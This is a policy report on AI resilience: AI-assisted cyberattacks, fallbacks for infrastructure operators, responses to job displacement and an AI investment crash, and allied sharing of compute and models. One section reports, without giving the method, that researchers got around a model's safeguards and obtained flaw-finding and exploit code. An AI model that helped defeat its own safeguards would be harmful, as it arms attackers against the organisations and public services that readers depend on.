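The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. The NCSC says the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, but did so faster, more persistently and at lower cost. In its latest annual report, 88 per cent of the attacks on large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including fraudulent messages and stolen accounts (ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*).

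The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He does not think the AISI tests prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, to match Astra's abilities during 2027. Operators may therefore have only months to prepare.

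The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and state pensions, shows the value of preparation. The department detected the intrusion on the night of 26 November 2026 and took a range of services offline as a precaution. Four days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attack appeared to have used AI, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that his statement is not a completed forensic finding.

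Regular payments continued. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, people with urgent problems could phone or visit a Jobcentre, and staff could backdate new claims where appropriate. Nobody would lose benefits for missing an appointment because of the attack. The department restored its services in stages because bringing them back too quickly could have created a bigger risk.

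In effect, the department kept its most important function running and let the others wait, which took people as well as computers. Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026) says 600 civil servants moved to the phone lines, while HeadTopics' *DWP urges public to hold off calls after AI-enabled cyber attack* puts the number of extra staff at more than 1,000. Some claimants reported missed payments, but the department saw no sign that the attack caused them.

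### What operators have to do

The NCSC tells organisations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days. But the CrowdStrike outage showed that an update installed everywhere at once can do as much damage as an attack. A water company could, for example, install an urgent update on 5 per cent of its office computers, wait an hour, and update the rest by evening. The controllers that run its pumps are harder to update, because updating one may mean stopping the pump, and manufacturers no longer issue updates for some older models. The NCSC advises taking internet-facing systems offline if nobody can scan, update or monitor them.

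The company should also separate its pump controls from its office network, so that a fraudulent email opened in the accounts department cannot give an intruder access to the pumps. It can install a one-way link that sends readings to the office but lets no commands back in. Engineers will then have to drive to a pumping station to change settings they used to change from home. Danfoss, which made some of the refrigeration controllers, advises customers not to connect them directly to the internet. But specialists quoted in Khaleej Times' *Hackers target supermarket freezers as Europe moves to prevent further attacks* (2026) warn that disconnecting equipment may leave the underlying weaknesses in place. A contractor's infected laptop, for example, can still carry malware into the plant.

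Offline backups need to include equipment settings as well as files. The French authorities advised shops to restore the affected refrigeration controllers to factory settings, which removes the attacker's changes but may also erase the shop's own settings. The water company should keep a printed list of the correct pressures and chemical doses at each site.

It also needs people who can use that list. Suppose the company has 40 pumping stations and one person can look after four by hand. Running them all manually takes ten people at a time. Since a week has 168 hours and each person works about 35, the company needs about 50 trained staff, before allowing for holidays and illness. If its continuity target requires only 12 stations, 15 are enough. They can do other jobs most of the time, provided they regularly practise running the stations by hand.

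The contract with an AI supplier should set out how the company can leave. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical functions, and a water company could do the same. Its contract should let it take its data and records, and require the supplier to warn of changes to the model, take part in tests, and keep the service running during the move. The company should also check what compensation it would receive after a failure. If it pays £20,000 a month and the supplier refunds only the fees for lost time, it would get about £670 for a day's outage, however much damage the outage caused.

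### Who should pay

Private companies make up 80 per cent of the owners and operators of American critical infrastructure, according to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*. When a service fails, they often lose much less than the public does. Suppose a water company has a 5 per cent chance each year of a day-long failure that would cost it £1 million and its customers £20 million. A fallback that prevents the failure costs £300,000 a year. The company's expected loss is only £50,000 a year, so it has little reason to buy the fallback. The expected loss to the company and its customers together is £1.05 million a year, so the fallback is well worth having.

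Regulation can require the company to buy the fallback. If the company passes the cost on to 500,000 households, each pays 60p a year. UK regulators have required banks to stay within their impact tolerances since March 2025. The planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would toughen the cyber security rules for services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. Operators would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours or face tougher penalties. Quick reporting helps to warn others but doesn't keep the water running, so the regulator also needs to check that the fallback works.

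Public funding could achieve the same result. The company would pay up to £50,000 for the fallback out of self-interest, and taxpayers would pay the remaining £250,000. This makes most sense for small operators that cannot raise their prices much, and for protection that many firms share. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also recommend public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. They based their priorities on interviews and a workshop with experts, though they disclose that some of them work for companies that could profit from the recommendations. But public funding can reward companies that have neglected their equipment. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for much of Britain's exposure.

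Insurance would help less here. An insurer covering the company's £1 million loss saves about £50,000 a year if the company has a fallback, so it cannot offer a discount large enough to pay for one. Insurers can still insist on cheaper precautions, such as tested backups, and their payments help firms recover. But a shared failure leads many customers to claim at once, so insurers limit what they cover. Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the losses from the CrowdStrike outage. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London market has also required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function, so whether a company is paid after an attack that severe could depend on who was responsible.

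It seems best to combine duties for large operators, public money for small ones, and insurance for the remaining losses. AI suppliers should have duties too. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, which would make federal resources available to protect it. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that choosing a lead agency could be difficult because several departments already have a role in AI policy.

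### Would such duties slow useful AI?

*The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, a commentary in SC Media, supports designation but argues that it should not become a "regulatory hammer" that slows the deployment of AI that organisations depend on. For example, if the water company has an AI system that would save £3 million a year by finding leaks, a six-month wait for regulatory approval would lose it £1.5 million, five times the yearly cost of the fallback.

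The commentary replies that planning for recovery can go ahead alongside adoption, and that building in security from the start is far cheaper than adding it later. This is convincing for a duty to keep the service running, since the company can use any AI it likes as long as it can cope without it, but less so for a rule that requires approval before every use. MITRE's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023) favours applying each sector's existing rules to the features that cause the risk, rather than imposing wholesale requirements. Under that approach, the leak finder would need little scrutiny if it only showed engineers where to dig, and much more if it could close valves by itself.

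There is also little sign that current rules have held adoption back. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry body, summarises five sector reviews that all found adoption moving faster than governance, even at the most capable organisations. Stricter rules might slow adoption more, but a regulator could reduce that effect by letting the water company use the valve-closing version in an advisory role during the review, with an engineer approving each closure.

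## Absorbing job losses and a fall in AI investment

Fallbacks can maintain the water supply when an AI system fails, but they do not help workers who lose their jobs because AI works well, or replace lost investment in data centres. Governments should prepare separately for these two economic shocks. In rapid displacement, AI replaces workers faster than they can find other jobs. In an investment crash, the share prices of AI companies fall sharply, and spending on chips and data centres falls with them.

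Rapid job losses and a crash in AI investment would have almost opposite causes. Jobs would disappear quickly if AI could do people's work cheaply, which should raise somebody's profits. Investment would crash if investors came to expect AI to earn less than they had hoped. The two could still coincide. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper for a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, points out that firms under pressure in a downturn might use AI to cut more staff.

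### How each shock would spread

| | Rapid displacement | Investment crash |
|---|---|---|
| Household income | Wages disappear, first in jobs that AI can do | Savings and pensions shrink; builders and technology staff lose jobs |
| Tax revenue | Less from wages, perhaps more from profits | Less from wages, profits and share sales |
| Credit | Households miss mortgage and card payments | Lenders to data centres lose money and lend less to everyone |
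| Defence budget | Competes with benefits, possibly for years | Tax revenue drops suddenly and borrowing may cost more |

Tax on higher profits may not make up for the lost tax on wages. Suppose a firm replaces staff who cost £10 million a year with an AI service that costs £2 million. If the government collected 30 per cent of the wages in tax, it loses £3 million. The firm's profit rises by £8 million, and a 25 per cent tax on that raises £2 million. The government is £1 million a year worse off before it pays any benefits. If the AI supplier is foreign, most of the tax on the supplier's own profit goes to another country.

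Defence budgets are exposed to a fall in tax revenue because they are small compared with total revenue. If a country collects 40 per cent of its national income in tax and spends 3 per cent on defence, a 5 per cent fall in revenue leaves a gap of 2 per cent of national income, equal to two-thirds of the defence budget. The government can borrow to cover the gap, but in a crash its allies may be trying to do the same.

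### Has mass displacement happened?

There was no sign of mass job displacement in the United States through mid-2026, though fewer young people worked in the occupations most exposed to AI than the trend elsewhere would suggest.

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. The paper found no widespread job losses. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

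The 19 per cent gap measures young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of them lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations grew from 100 to 110, employment in the exposed ones fell from 100 to about 89. If employment in the less exposed occupations grew to 125 instead, employment in the exposed ones would have grown slightly, to 101. Overall US employment has risen by about 6 per cent since late 2022, according to GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026).

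The gap may have causes other than AI. The think tank Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes the general method of combining estimates of each occupation's exposure to AI with employment records. This method can show that exposed occupations did worse, but not that a particular employer used AI instead of hiring a graduate. In an earlier version of the payroll study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) allowed for shocks to individual firms, so a bad year at one large employer should not explain the result. They found a gap of 16 per cent, concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting the worker.

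Remote work, rather than AI, might lead employers to hire fewer beginners for exposed jobs. Many of these jobs can be done from home, where beginners may learn less from their colleagues. But the pattern remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded occupations that people can do remotely, and also when they excluded technology firms. Remote work is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it may explain part of it.

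The timing is also consistent with other causes. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only on 30 November that year, so any decline that began much earlier must have had another cause, such as rising interest rates.

Payroll records also cannot show what happened to the young people firms did not hire. Some may be unemployed, but others may be studying or working in another occupation, so the gap need not cause a jump in graduate unemployment. A government that wants early warning should therefore compare payroll records with household surveys. It should worry more if the gap spreads to experienced workers, who are more likely to have mortgages and children.

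### How companies pay for AI

In March 2026, Ramzanali put the year's planned capital spending by Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at about $700 billion. After the first-quarter results, the planned total was about $725 billion even without Oracle, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune reported in July that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion.

This spending will pay off only if the industry earns revenue that mostly does not exist yet. Analysts at the bank J.P. Morgan expected $5 trillion of investment over five years and estimated that the industry would need $650 billion a year in revenue to justify it. The consultancy Bain put the figure at $2 trillion. OpenAI earned $13 billion in 2025 and Anthropic $4 billion. By August 2026, Reuters, citing a source, reported annualised revenue of more than $65 billion for Anthropic, and The Business Times reported more than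 $40 billion for OpenAI. Together that is about a sixth of the annual revenue J.P. Morgan thought necessary. The gap has narrowed a good deal since Ramzanali wrote, though annualised revenue assumes that recent sales continue for a full year.

The largest companies first paid for AI investment out of profits and now borrow heavily as well. Alphabet's long-term debt rose from about $15 billion to $49 billion in 2025. Meta had none in 2021 and $59 billion by 2025. That excludes the debt for a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana, which Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl placed in a separate company. Separate companies of this kind hold at least $120 billion of debt that does not appear in technology firms' own accounts. Much of the money comes from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system and often invest on behalf of pension funds and insurers. Many people therefore have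 savings at stake in data centres without knowing it.

Suppliers also invest in their customers. Nvidia, for example, owns part of OpenAI and sells it chips. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a customer that buys $8 billion of chips a year and the customer fails, the chip maker loses both the investment and the sales. Lenders may then lose confidence in the chip maker's other customers.

Ramzanali distinguishes a bust that mainly hurts the technology industry from a crash of the whole economy. His example of the first is the dot-com bust, when the Nasdaq share index lost about 80 per cent of its value between March 2000 and October 2002 and 200,000 people in Silicon Valley lost their jobs. His example of the second is 2008, when a housing crisis spread through the banks and nearly nine million Americans lost their jobs. He thinks an AI crash could resemble 2008 because much of the borrowing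 is hard to see and the economy depends heavily on AI spending. AI-related investment accounted for over 90 per cent of US growth in the first half of 2025, though that share would be smaller after subtracting imported chips, which add to spending but not to American output.

The outcome may also be milder, because the biggest spenders have profitable older businesses and held more than $350 billion in cash and similar assets. They could survive losses that would have destroyed a dot-com start-up. Smaller companies are more fragile. CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, had $14 billion of debt and only $5 billion of revenue in 2025.

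Falling share prices could do more damage than failed loans. Ramzanali cites an estimate by the economist Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, that a fall on the scale of the dot-com crash could cost American households over $20 trillion. If households cut spending by three cents for each dollar lost, businesses would lose $600 billion of sales. The Bank of England's exercise on private markets covers part of this risk.

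### Proposals for preparing early

In RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026), Ramzanali and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that resilience should be the central goal of AI policy because experts disagree so strongly about where the technology is heading. They reject both governments' past inaction on social media and their current wait-and-see approach to AI. They draw on engineering, psychology and ecology, and apply the idea of resilience to the economy, individuals and communities, and national security. Their argument is strongest for measures that would be useful in many possible futures, such as unemployment benefit, which helps a laid-off designer whether she lost her job to AI or to an AI company's bankruptcy.

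Ramzanali's own paper sets out detailed measures for the US Congress to prepare before a crash. He thinks Congress wrote its financial reforms after 2008 in too much of a hurry. His proposals include:

- wider unemployment insurance, and an end to rules that make people work to qualify for food, housing or medical aid
- a public programme to employ displaced software developers, designers and other knowledge workers
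- public purchase of data centres whose owners go bankrupt
- full disclosure of how companies finance data centres
- a ban on suppliers buying shares in their customers, if that practice helps cause a crash
- a law to stop companies that make AI models from owning data centres or designing chips

The last proposal would make Alphabet sell Google Cloud and make Microsoft separate from its cloud business. Ramzanali argues that independent cloud companies would have less reason to subsidise AI developers, so one company's failure would spread less. But if Congress required the sales just after a crash, many large sellers would be looking for buyers in a weak market. Disclosure could start now, and regulators need it to judge whether more drastic measures are necessary.

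### Choosing the right tool

The speeds in this table are rough judgements.

| Tool | How fast it acts | Shock it fits | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Weeks | Both | May run out before people find work |
| Wage insurance | Months | Displacement | Pays only those who find a new job |
| Retraining | Months to years | Displacement | May teach skills that AI soon replaces |
| Broader taxes | A year or more | Displacement | Taxes on technology firms bring in less in a crash |
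| Bank capital | Days to release, years to build up | Crash | Does not protect lenders outside banking |
| Public purchase of compute | Months | Crash | Helps few of those who lose jobs |

Unemployment insurance is the best place to start because it can help in both shocks and has good evidence behind it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Congress raised weekly payments by $600 and later by $300, extended them by up to 53 weeks, and included gig workers. Ramzanali reports that this stabilised household finances and did little to discourage people from working. Outdated computer systems delayed some payments, so a government should test how many new claims its system can handle in a week.

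Benefit rules written for ordinary recessions may not suit an AI crash. American states can ask to suspend some work requirements for benefits in places with high unemployment, but Ramzanali expects an AI crash to hit particular occupations rather than particular places. A thousand unemployed translators spread across the country would barely change any one county's unemployment rate. Benefits may also replace too little of a professional's salary, and Brookings lists more generous payments among the ideas under discussion.

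Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone takes a lower-paid job. If an accountant who earned £4,000 a month finds work at £3,000, insurance covering half the gap would pay her £500 a month. A former US commerce secretary, writing in DT Next, suggests combining temporary wage insurance with a four-month qualification instead of another master's degree. Workers lose less on a short course if the advice about what to study turns out to be wrong. American politicians urged children to learn to code for over a decade, and some software developers now say they are losing work to AI.

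*Resilient by Design* proposes a single scheme for workers displaced by AI, combining longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. Deciding who qualifies would be difficult, because some companies blame AI for redundancies they would have made anyway, while others may replace staff with AI and call it restructuring. Paying everyone made redundant, whatever the reason, would be simpler but would cost more.

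The same proposal includes a small cash payment to everyone, funded by a tax on the digital sector. The government could increase the payment if jobs became scarce across the economy. Ramzanali opposes universal basic income as a response to unemployment caused by automation and prefers to spend on people who have lost their jobs. His approach gives more to each person who needs help while displacement is limited to a few occupations. A universal payment makes more sense if most people can no longer find work, but a tax on digital companies would raise the least money during an AI crash, so the payment would need other funding too.

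Bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, limits how far a crash spreads through lending. Suppose a bank has £10 billion of capital and £100 billion of loans, including £8 billion to data centre companies. If it writes off half of the data centre loans, it is left with £6 billion of capital and £96 billion of loans. If the rules require capital worth 8 per cent of loans, the bank can support only £75 billion of loans and must cut lending by £21 billion. A regulator could prevent the cut by lowering the requirement to 6.25 per cent, but the bank would have less protection against further losses, and the change would not help a pension fund that lost money in private credit.

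A government that buys a bankrupt company's data centre gets compute cheaply, and Ramzanali suggests that America's national laboratories could run some of these sites for researchers. The sites could also host the fallback models that ministries need. But the purchase price is only part of the cost. A site that draws 100 megawatts all year at $60 a megawatt-hour uses about $53 million of electricity, and its chips will soon be out of date. Ramzanali also warns government bidders against pushing up the price.

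He opposes bailing out AI companies. A crash could still leave a hospital or ministry without a service it relies on if its AI supplier went bankrupt overnight. A government can keep the service running under an administrator while the shareholders lose their money, provided it has the legal power to do so and knows which services it needs.

### What the benefits would cost

The bill for extra unemployment benefit depends on how many people lose their jobs, for how long, and how much each receives:

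*bill = workforce × share who lose their jobs × months × monthly benefit*

The table uses Ramzanali's figures to estimate roughly what six months' unemployment would cost in the United States. Nearly two million software developers made up 1.2 per cent of the workforce in 2024, which implies a workforce of about 160 million. At the peak in 2020, 30 million unemployment claims cost $120 billion a month, or $4,000 each. The temporary supplement of $600 a week accounted for about $2,600 of that, leaving an ordinary benefit of roughly $1,400.

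| Share who lose their jobs | People | Ordinary benefit | Benefit at the 2020 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.6 million | $13 billion | $38 billion |
| 5 per cent | 8 million | $67 billion | $192 billion |

Even the largest figure is less than two months of benefits at the 2020 peak, so the United States could probably afford a temporary shock of this size. But the calculation assumes that everyone qualifies for benefits and finds work after exactly six months. If 5 per cent of the workforce lost their jobs at the same time, they would compete for the same vacancies. If they were out of work for nine months on average, the cost of regular benefits would rise from $67 billion to about $101 billion, and many people would need an extension because most states stop paying after 26 weeks.

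The calculation also leaves out lost taxes. If each worker had earned $5,000 a month and paid a quarter of it in tax, the government would lose another $12 billion in the 1 per cent case and $60 billion in the 5 per cent case, nearly doubling the ordinary bill. Retraining, health cover and the further jobs lost when unemployed people spend less would add to the cost. If AI had displaced the workers, higher profits from AI would offset some of it. Jackson wants countries to judge AI by its net benefit and counts displacement among the harms to subtract.

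The households bear the largest cost missing from the table. An ordinary benefit of $1,400 replaces 28 per cent of a $5,000 wage. Even after receiving benefits, the workers would lose about $35 billion before tax over six months in the 1 per cent case and $173 billion in the 5 per cent case.

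## Sharing computing capacity, chips and model access among allies

Allies may be able to use each other's data centres, chips, models and people in a crisis if they settle the details beforehand. A government can borrow money to pay unemployment benefit, but it cannot build a chip factory or train a frontier model in the middle of a crisis. Many allies depend on the United States for most of these resources, and in June 2026 the US government cut off foreign users of two leading AI models without notice.

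### What allies can pool

| What allies share | What they have to arrange beforehand |
|---|---|
| Backup sites abroad | Laws that let the data leave, legal protection in the host country, fresh copies, a rehearsed restart |
| Reserved compute | A paid reservation, copies of the software, rules on whose work gives way |
| Chips and equipment | Stocks, export licences, servers that accept the same parts |
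| Frontier models | Consent from the supplier and its government, vetted users, secure networks |
| Trained responders | Security clearances, permission to work on another country's networks, joint practice |

Reserved computing capacity is more useful to an ally than a general promise to help. A spare data centre that can run the workloads of two of five allies is enough if there is a fire in one capital, but not in a war that affects all five.

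Responders also need time. Ukraine asked for a Lithuanian-led European cyber response team in February 2022, and the team was activated only two days before the invasion. Allies can reduce the delay by training together on the same tools. At NATO's 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, participants built and tested AI agents for cyber operations, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

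### How Ukraine moved its records abroad

Ukrainian law used to require government bodies to keep certain data on servers inside the country. Parliament passed a law on cloud services on 17 February 2022, a week before the invasion. On 12 March, the government passed a resolution allowing ministries to put public registers in foreign data centres during martial law.

Amazon says its staff met Ukrainian officials in London on the day of the invasion and listed what to save first, including the population register and the land and tax records. Within days, Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage units through Poland. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved 270 applications and four petabytes of customer data in under 45 days. By mid-2022, more than ten petabytes had left the country. Sending that much data over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about 93 days, so carrying some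 of it out on disks helped.

Sizeland (2025), in *Resilience first*, credits decisions Ukraine made before the invasion and writes that the country had already moved its critical systems by then. The dates above suggest that the law changed first and much of the data moved after the war began.

Because Ukraine had copies of its records abroad, a missile could destroy a ministry's server room without erasing the record of who owned a house or was owed a pension. To destroy the copies as well, Russia would have had to attack sites in other countries, some of them NATO members. The copies help soldiers much less, because a land register is still correct after an hour offline but the position of a Russian gun may be useless after five minutes. Kaluderovic argues that moving the data abroad made Ukraine less vulnerable to missiles but dependent on links that Russia can jam. Ukraine also has little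 capacity to fall back on at home, with about 58 data centres to Russia's 251.

### Estonia's data embassy

Estonia made a similar arrangement in peacetime. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important databases, such as the population, land and business registers, in a Luxembourg government data centre. Estonia controls the servers, and the agreement protects them much as diplomatic law protects an embassy, so Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission. An ordinary contract with a cloud company lacks this protection, since a court or government may be able to order the company to hand over the data or stop the service.

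A data embassy for AI would need chips as well as data storage, and a copy of a model whose owner has agreed to keep it there. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would let foreign governments set up data embassies on its territory, but these would face the same risks as other Gulf sites. A government choosing a host should consider whether the same enemy could attack both countries, and whether the two could still communicate if an undersea cable broke.

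### What NATO members have promised

Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty commits all 32 members to maintain and develop their capacity to resist armed attack through "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid". It does not set a required amount or a penalty. In 2016 NATO added seven baseline requirements for national resilience, covering continuity of government, energy, food and water, communications, transport, mass casualties and large movements of people.

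At The Hague in June 2025, NATO members agreed to spend 5 per cent of national income a year on defence and security by 2035. At least 3.5 per cent is for core defence, and up to 1.5 per cent may go on protecting infrastructure and networks, civil preparedness, innovation and the arms industry. Members must submit annual plans for reaching the 3.5 per cent, but not for the rest. They will review the balance of spending in 2029, and face no penalty for missing either figure.

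The 1.5 per cent is a weak commitment to resilience because "up to" sets a ceiling, and the category is so broad that Italian ministers suggested counting a bridge to Sicily. A country with a national income of £3 trillion could spend £45 billion a year on roads, ports and shell factories without buying a fallback for any AI system. Anyone checking the country's record should ask which vital functions the money protects and whether those functions have met their continuity targets in a test.

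At the Ankara summit in July 2026, NATO leaders promised to develop an interoperable transatlantic cloud for warfighting and to adopt AI models (Donmez, 2026, *NATO reaffirms alliance unity, collective defense in Ankara declaration*). They also reaffirmed the Hague commitment, according to Știrile ProTV's *Declarația finală a Summitului NATO*. A shared cloud could let a member whose data centre has failed run its software on another member's, but the allies would first have to agree on who pays and whose work stops to make room. Noyes and Humpal argue in *How to actually share America’s defense burden with allies* that a surge in American support for allies' resilience would strengthen deterrence.

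### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. The United States announced it in 2025, and the United Arab Emirates became its ninth signatory in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security*. By June it had 20 member countries and the EU, according to the list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

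Only ten members signed its more detailed San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces, defines the technologies and infrastructure that members should protect and calls their protection "a shared endeavor". Members also resolved to set up working groups. The five proposed so far include one on supply chain cooperation and another on security and resilience.

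The declaration sets no spending target, deadline or penalty, and it does not oblige anyone to supply a partner during a shortage. Its signatories include the home countries of the three main makers of AI memory chips. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced processors, did not sign and is not on The National's list of members. The Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print those processors, is a member but did not sign in November.

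One Pax Silica project, Pax Pass, could have practical effects sooner. It would give members' AI goods pre-approved, faster processing when they pass through Panama. This would shorten delays caused by paperwork, but it wouldn't help if a factory had nothing to ship.

### Chips and memory

AI servers need processors and fast memory, and a shortage of either leaves the other idle. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory and most ordinary memory. When they switched capacity to AI in late 2025, ordinary memory prices rose for everyone, so even a hospital that uses no AI can pay more for its next server.

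Stockpiles can help within months. If a country's fallback services use 2,000 chips and 5 per cent fail each year, about 300 spares would keep those services running for three years without new supplies. At $30,000 each, the spares would cost $9 million. Stockpiling enough for growth would cost far more, so the government should stockpile only enough to meet its continuity targets and replace the oldest spares as it buys new servers.

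Building a second chip factory takes years. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes less advanced chips, took under three years from the start of construction. Once built, a second factory may still rely on the same suppliers as the first. The Arizona factory at first sent AI chips to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processors to memory. Chip makers also need helium, and Qatar normally supplies about a third of the world's, much of it by ship through the Strait of Hormuz. The National reports that traffic there stopped for several weeks during the Iran war.

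Governments could agree on rules for sharing within months, but the rules would only divide the chips that already exist. There is a precedent in oil, where members of the International Energy Agency agreed after the 1973 embargo to hold emergency stocks, now at least 90 days of net imports, and to share oil in a severe shortage. Chips are harder to share because a server built for one kind may not accept another. The EU's 2023 Chips Act is a partial equivalent of the oil agreement, as it lets the European Commission require certain factories to fill priority orders first in a declared crisis.

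### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to vetted cyber defenders. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for the company. This order was separate from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter contained no detailed explanation of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

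The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several older or weaker models could do the same. It has an interest in playing down the danger, though it also reports that US government testers found the safeguards very strong. The order may also have come because US officials were reportedly worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5 (Engadget, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, 2026).

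Americans lost access too, reportedly including parts of the National Security Agency, which defends US government networks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). But Americans were the first to get it back. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, reportedly more than 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day, but many foreign defenders were still waiting for Mythos 5.

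In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need to check their AI users' nationality. Such checks could keep American users online under a similar order, but they would be little use to an allied ministry, where nearly everyone is a foreign national. A second American supplier may not help either, because the same government can restrict both at once. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

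Returning customers also had to retest their services, because one that worked on 11 June might behave differently on 1 July. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

### Which allies can use restricted cyber models

Ten days before the order, Anthropic announced that it would offer Mythos to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI* reports that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, were among them. The European Commission confirmed only in September that ENISA had Mythos 5, and said the agency would not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

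OpenAI offers its cyber models to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak. This table combines OpenAI's account with Business Standard's report.

| Defender | Known access |
|---|---|
| NATO's communications agency | OpenAI's cyber models |
| ENISA | OpenAI's cyber models; Mythos 5 but not 5.1, as of September |
| National cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland | OpenAI's cyber models |
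| Ukraine's digital ministry | OpenAI's Daybreak, to protect civilian infrastructure |
| UK AI Security Institute | Earlier Mythos models for testing; reportedly not 5.1, as of September |

Some evidence suggests that this access is useful. ENISA and the EU's emergency response team used several frontier models to review 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them. Poland's response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of widely used network equipment, and the manufacturer fixed them.

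NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process, in a month, which would cost $1.5 million at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the head of NATO's communications agency expects the experience to help the agency compare rival products. The agency should also find out how much of the work it could do with a model that no government can withdraw.

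### Alternatives to renting from one ally

Control over access to frontier AI gives Washington influence over its allies, much as control of supplies gave Truman influence over the French army. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes European frustration at waiting for access while Washington switched between restricting and expanding it. The United States also has reasons to keep allies supplied, since fixing a flaw they find in shared software may protect American networks too. Allies still need a way to manage if access stops. The judgements in this table are rough.

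| Option | Cost | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National model | Very high, every year | Control over training and use | Probably less capable, and still needs foreign chips |
| Open-weight model on its own computers | Low to moderate | Nobody can withdraw a copy already downloaded | Usually behind the frontier |
| Joint European or middle-power project | High, but shared | More money, power and skilled staff than one country has | Slow, with disputes over sites and access |
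| Binding access guarantee | Little money, but something in return | Access to the best models, with notice before withdrawal | The supplier's government may break it |

Open-weight models are the quickest safeguard. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 was among the models that reproduced the Fable 5 findings in Anthropic's tests. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a government should test them for hidden faults and run them on isolated networks. The government also needs its own chips, because a downloaded model is no use if the only computers that can run it belong to a foreign cloud company.

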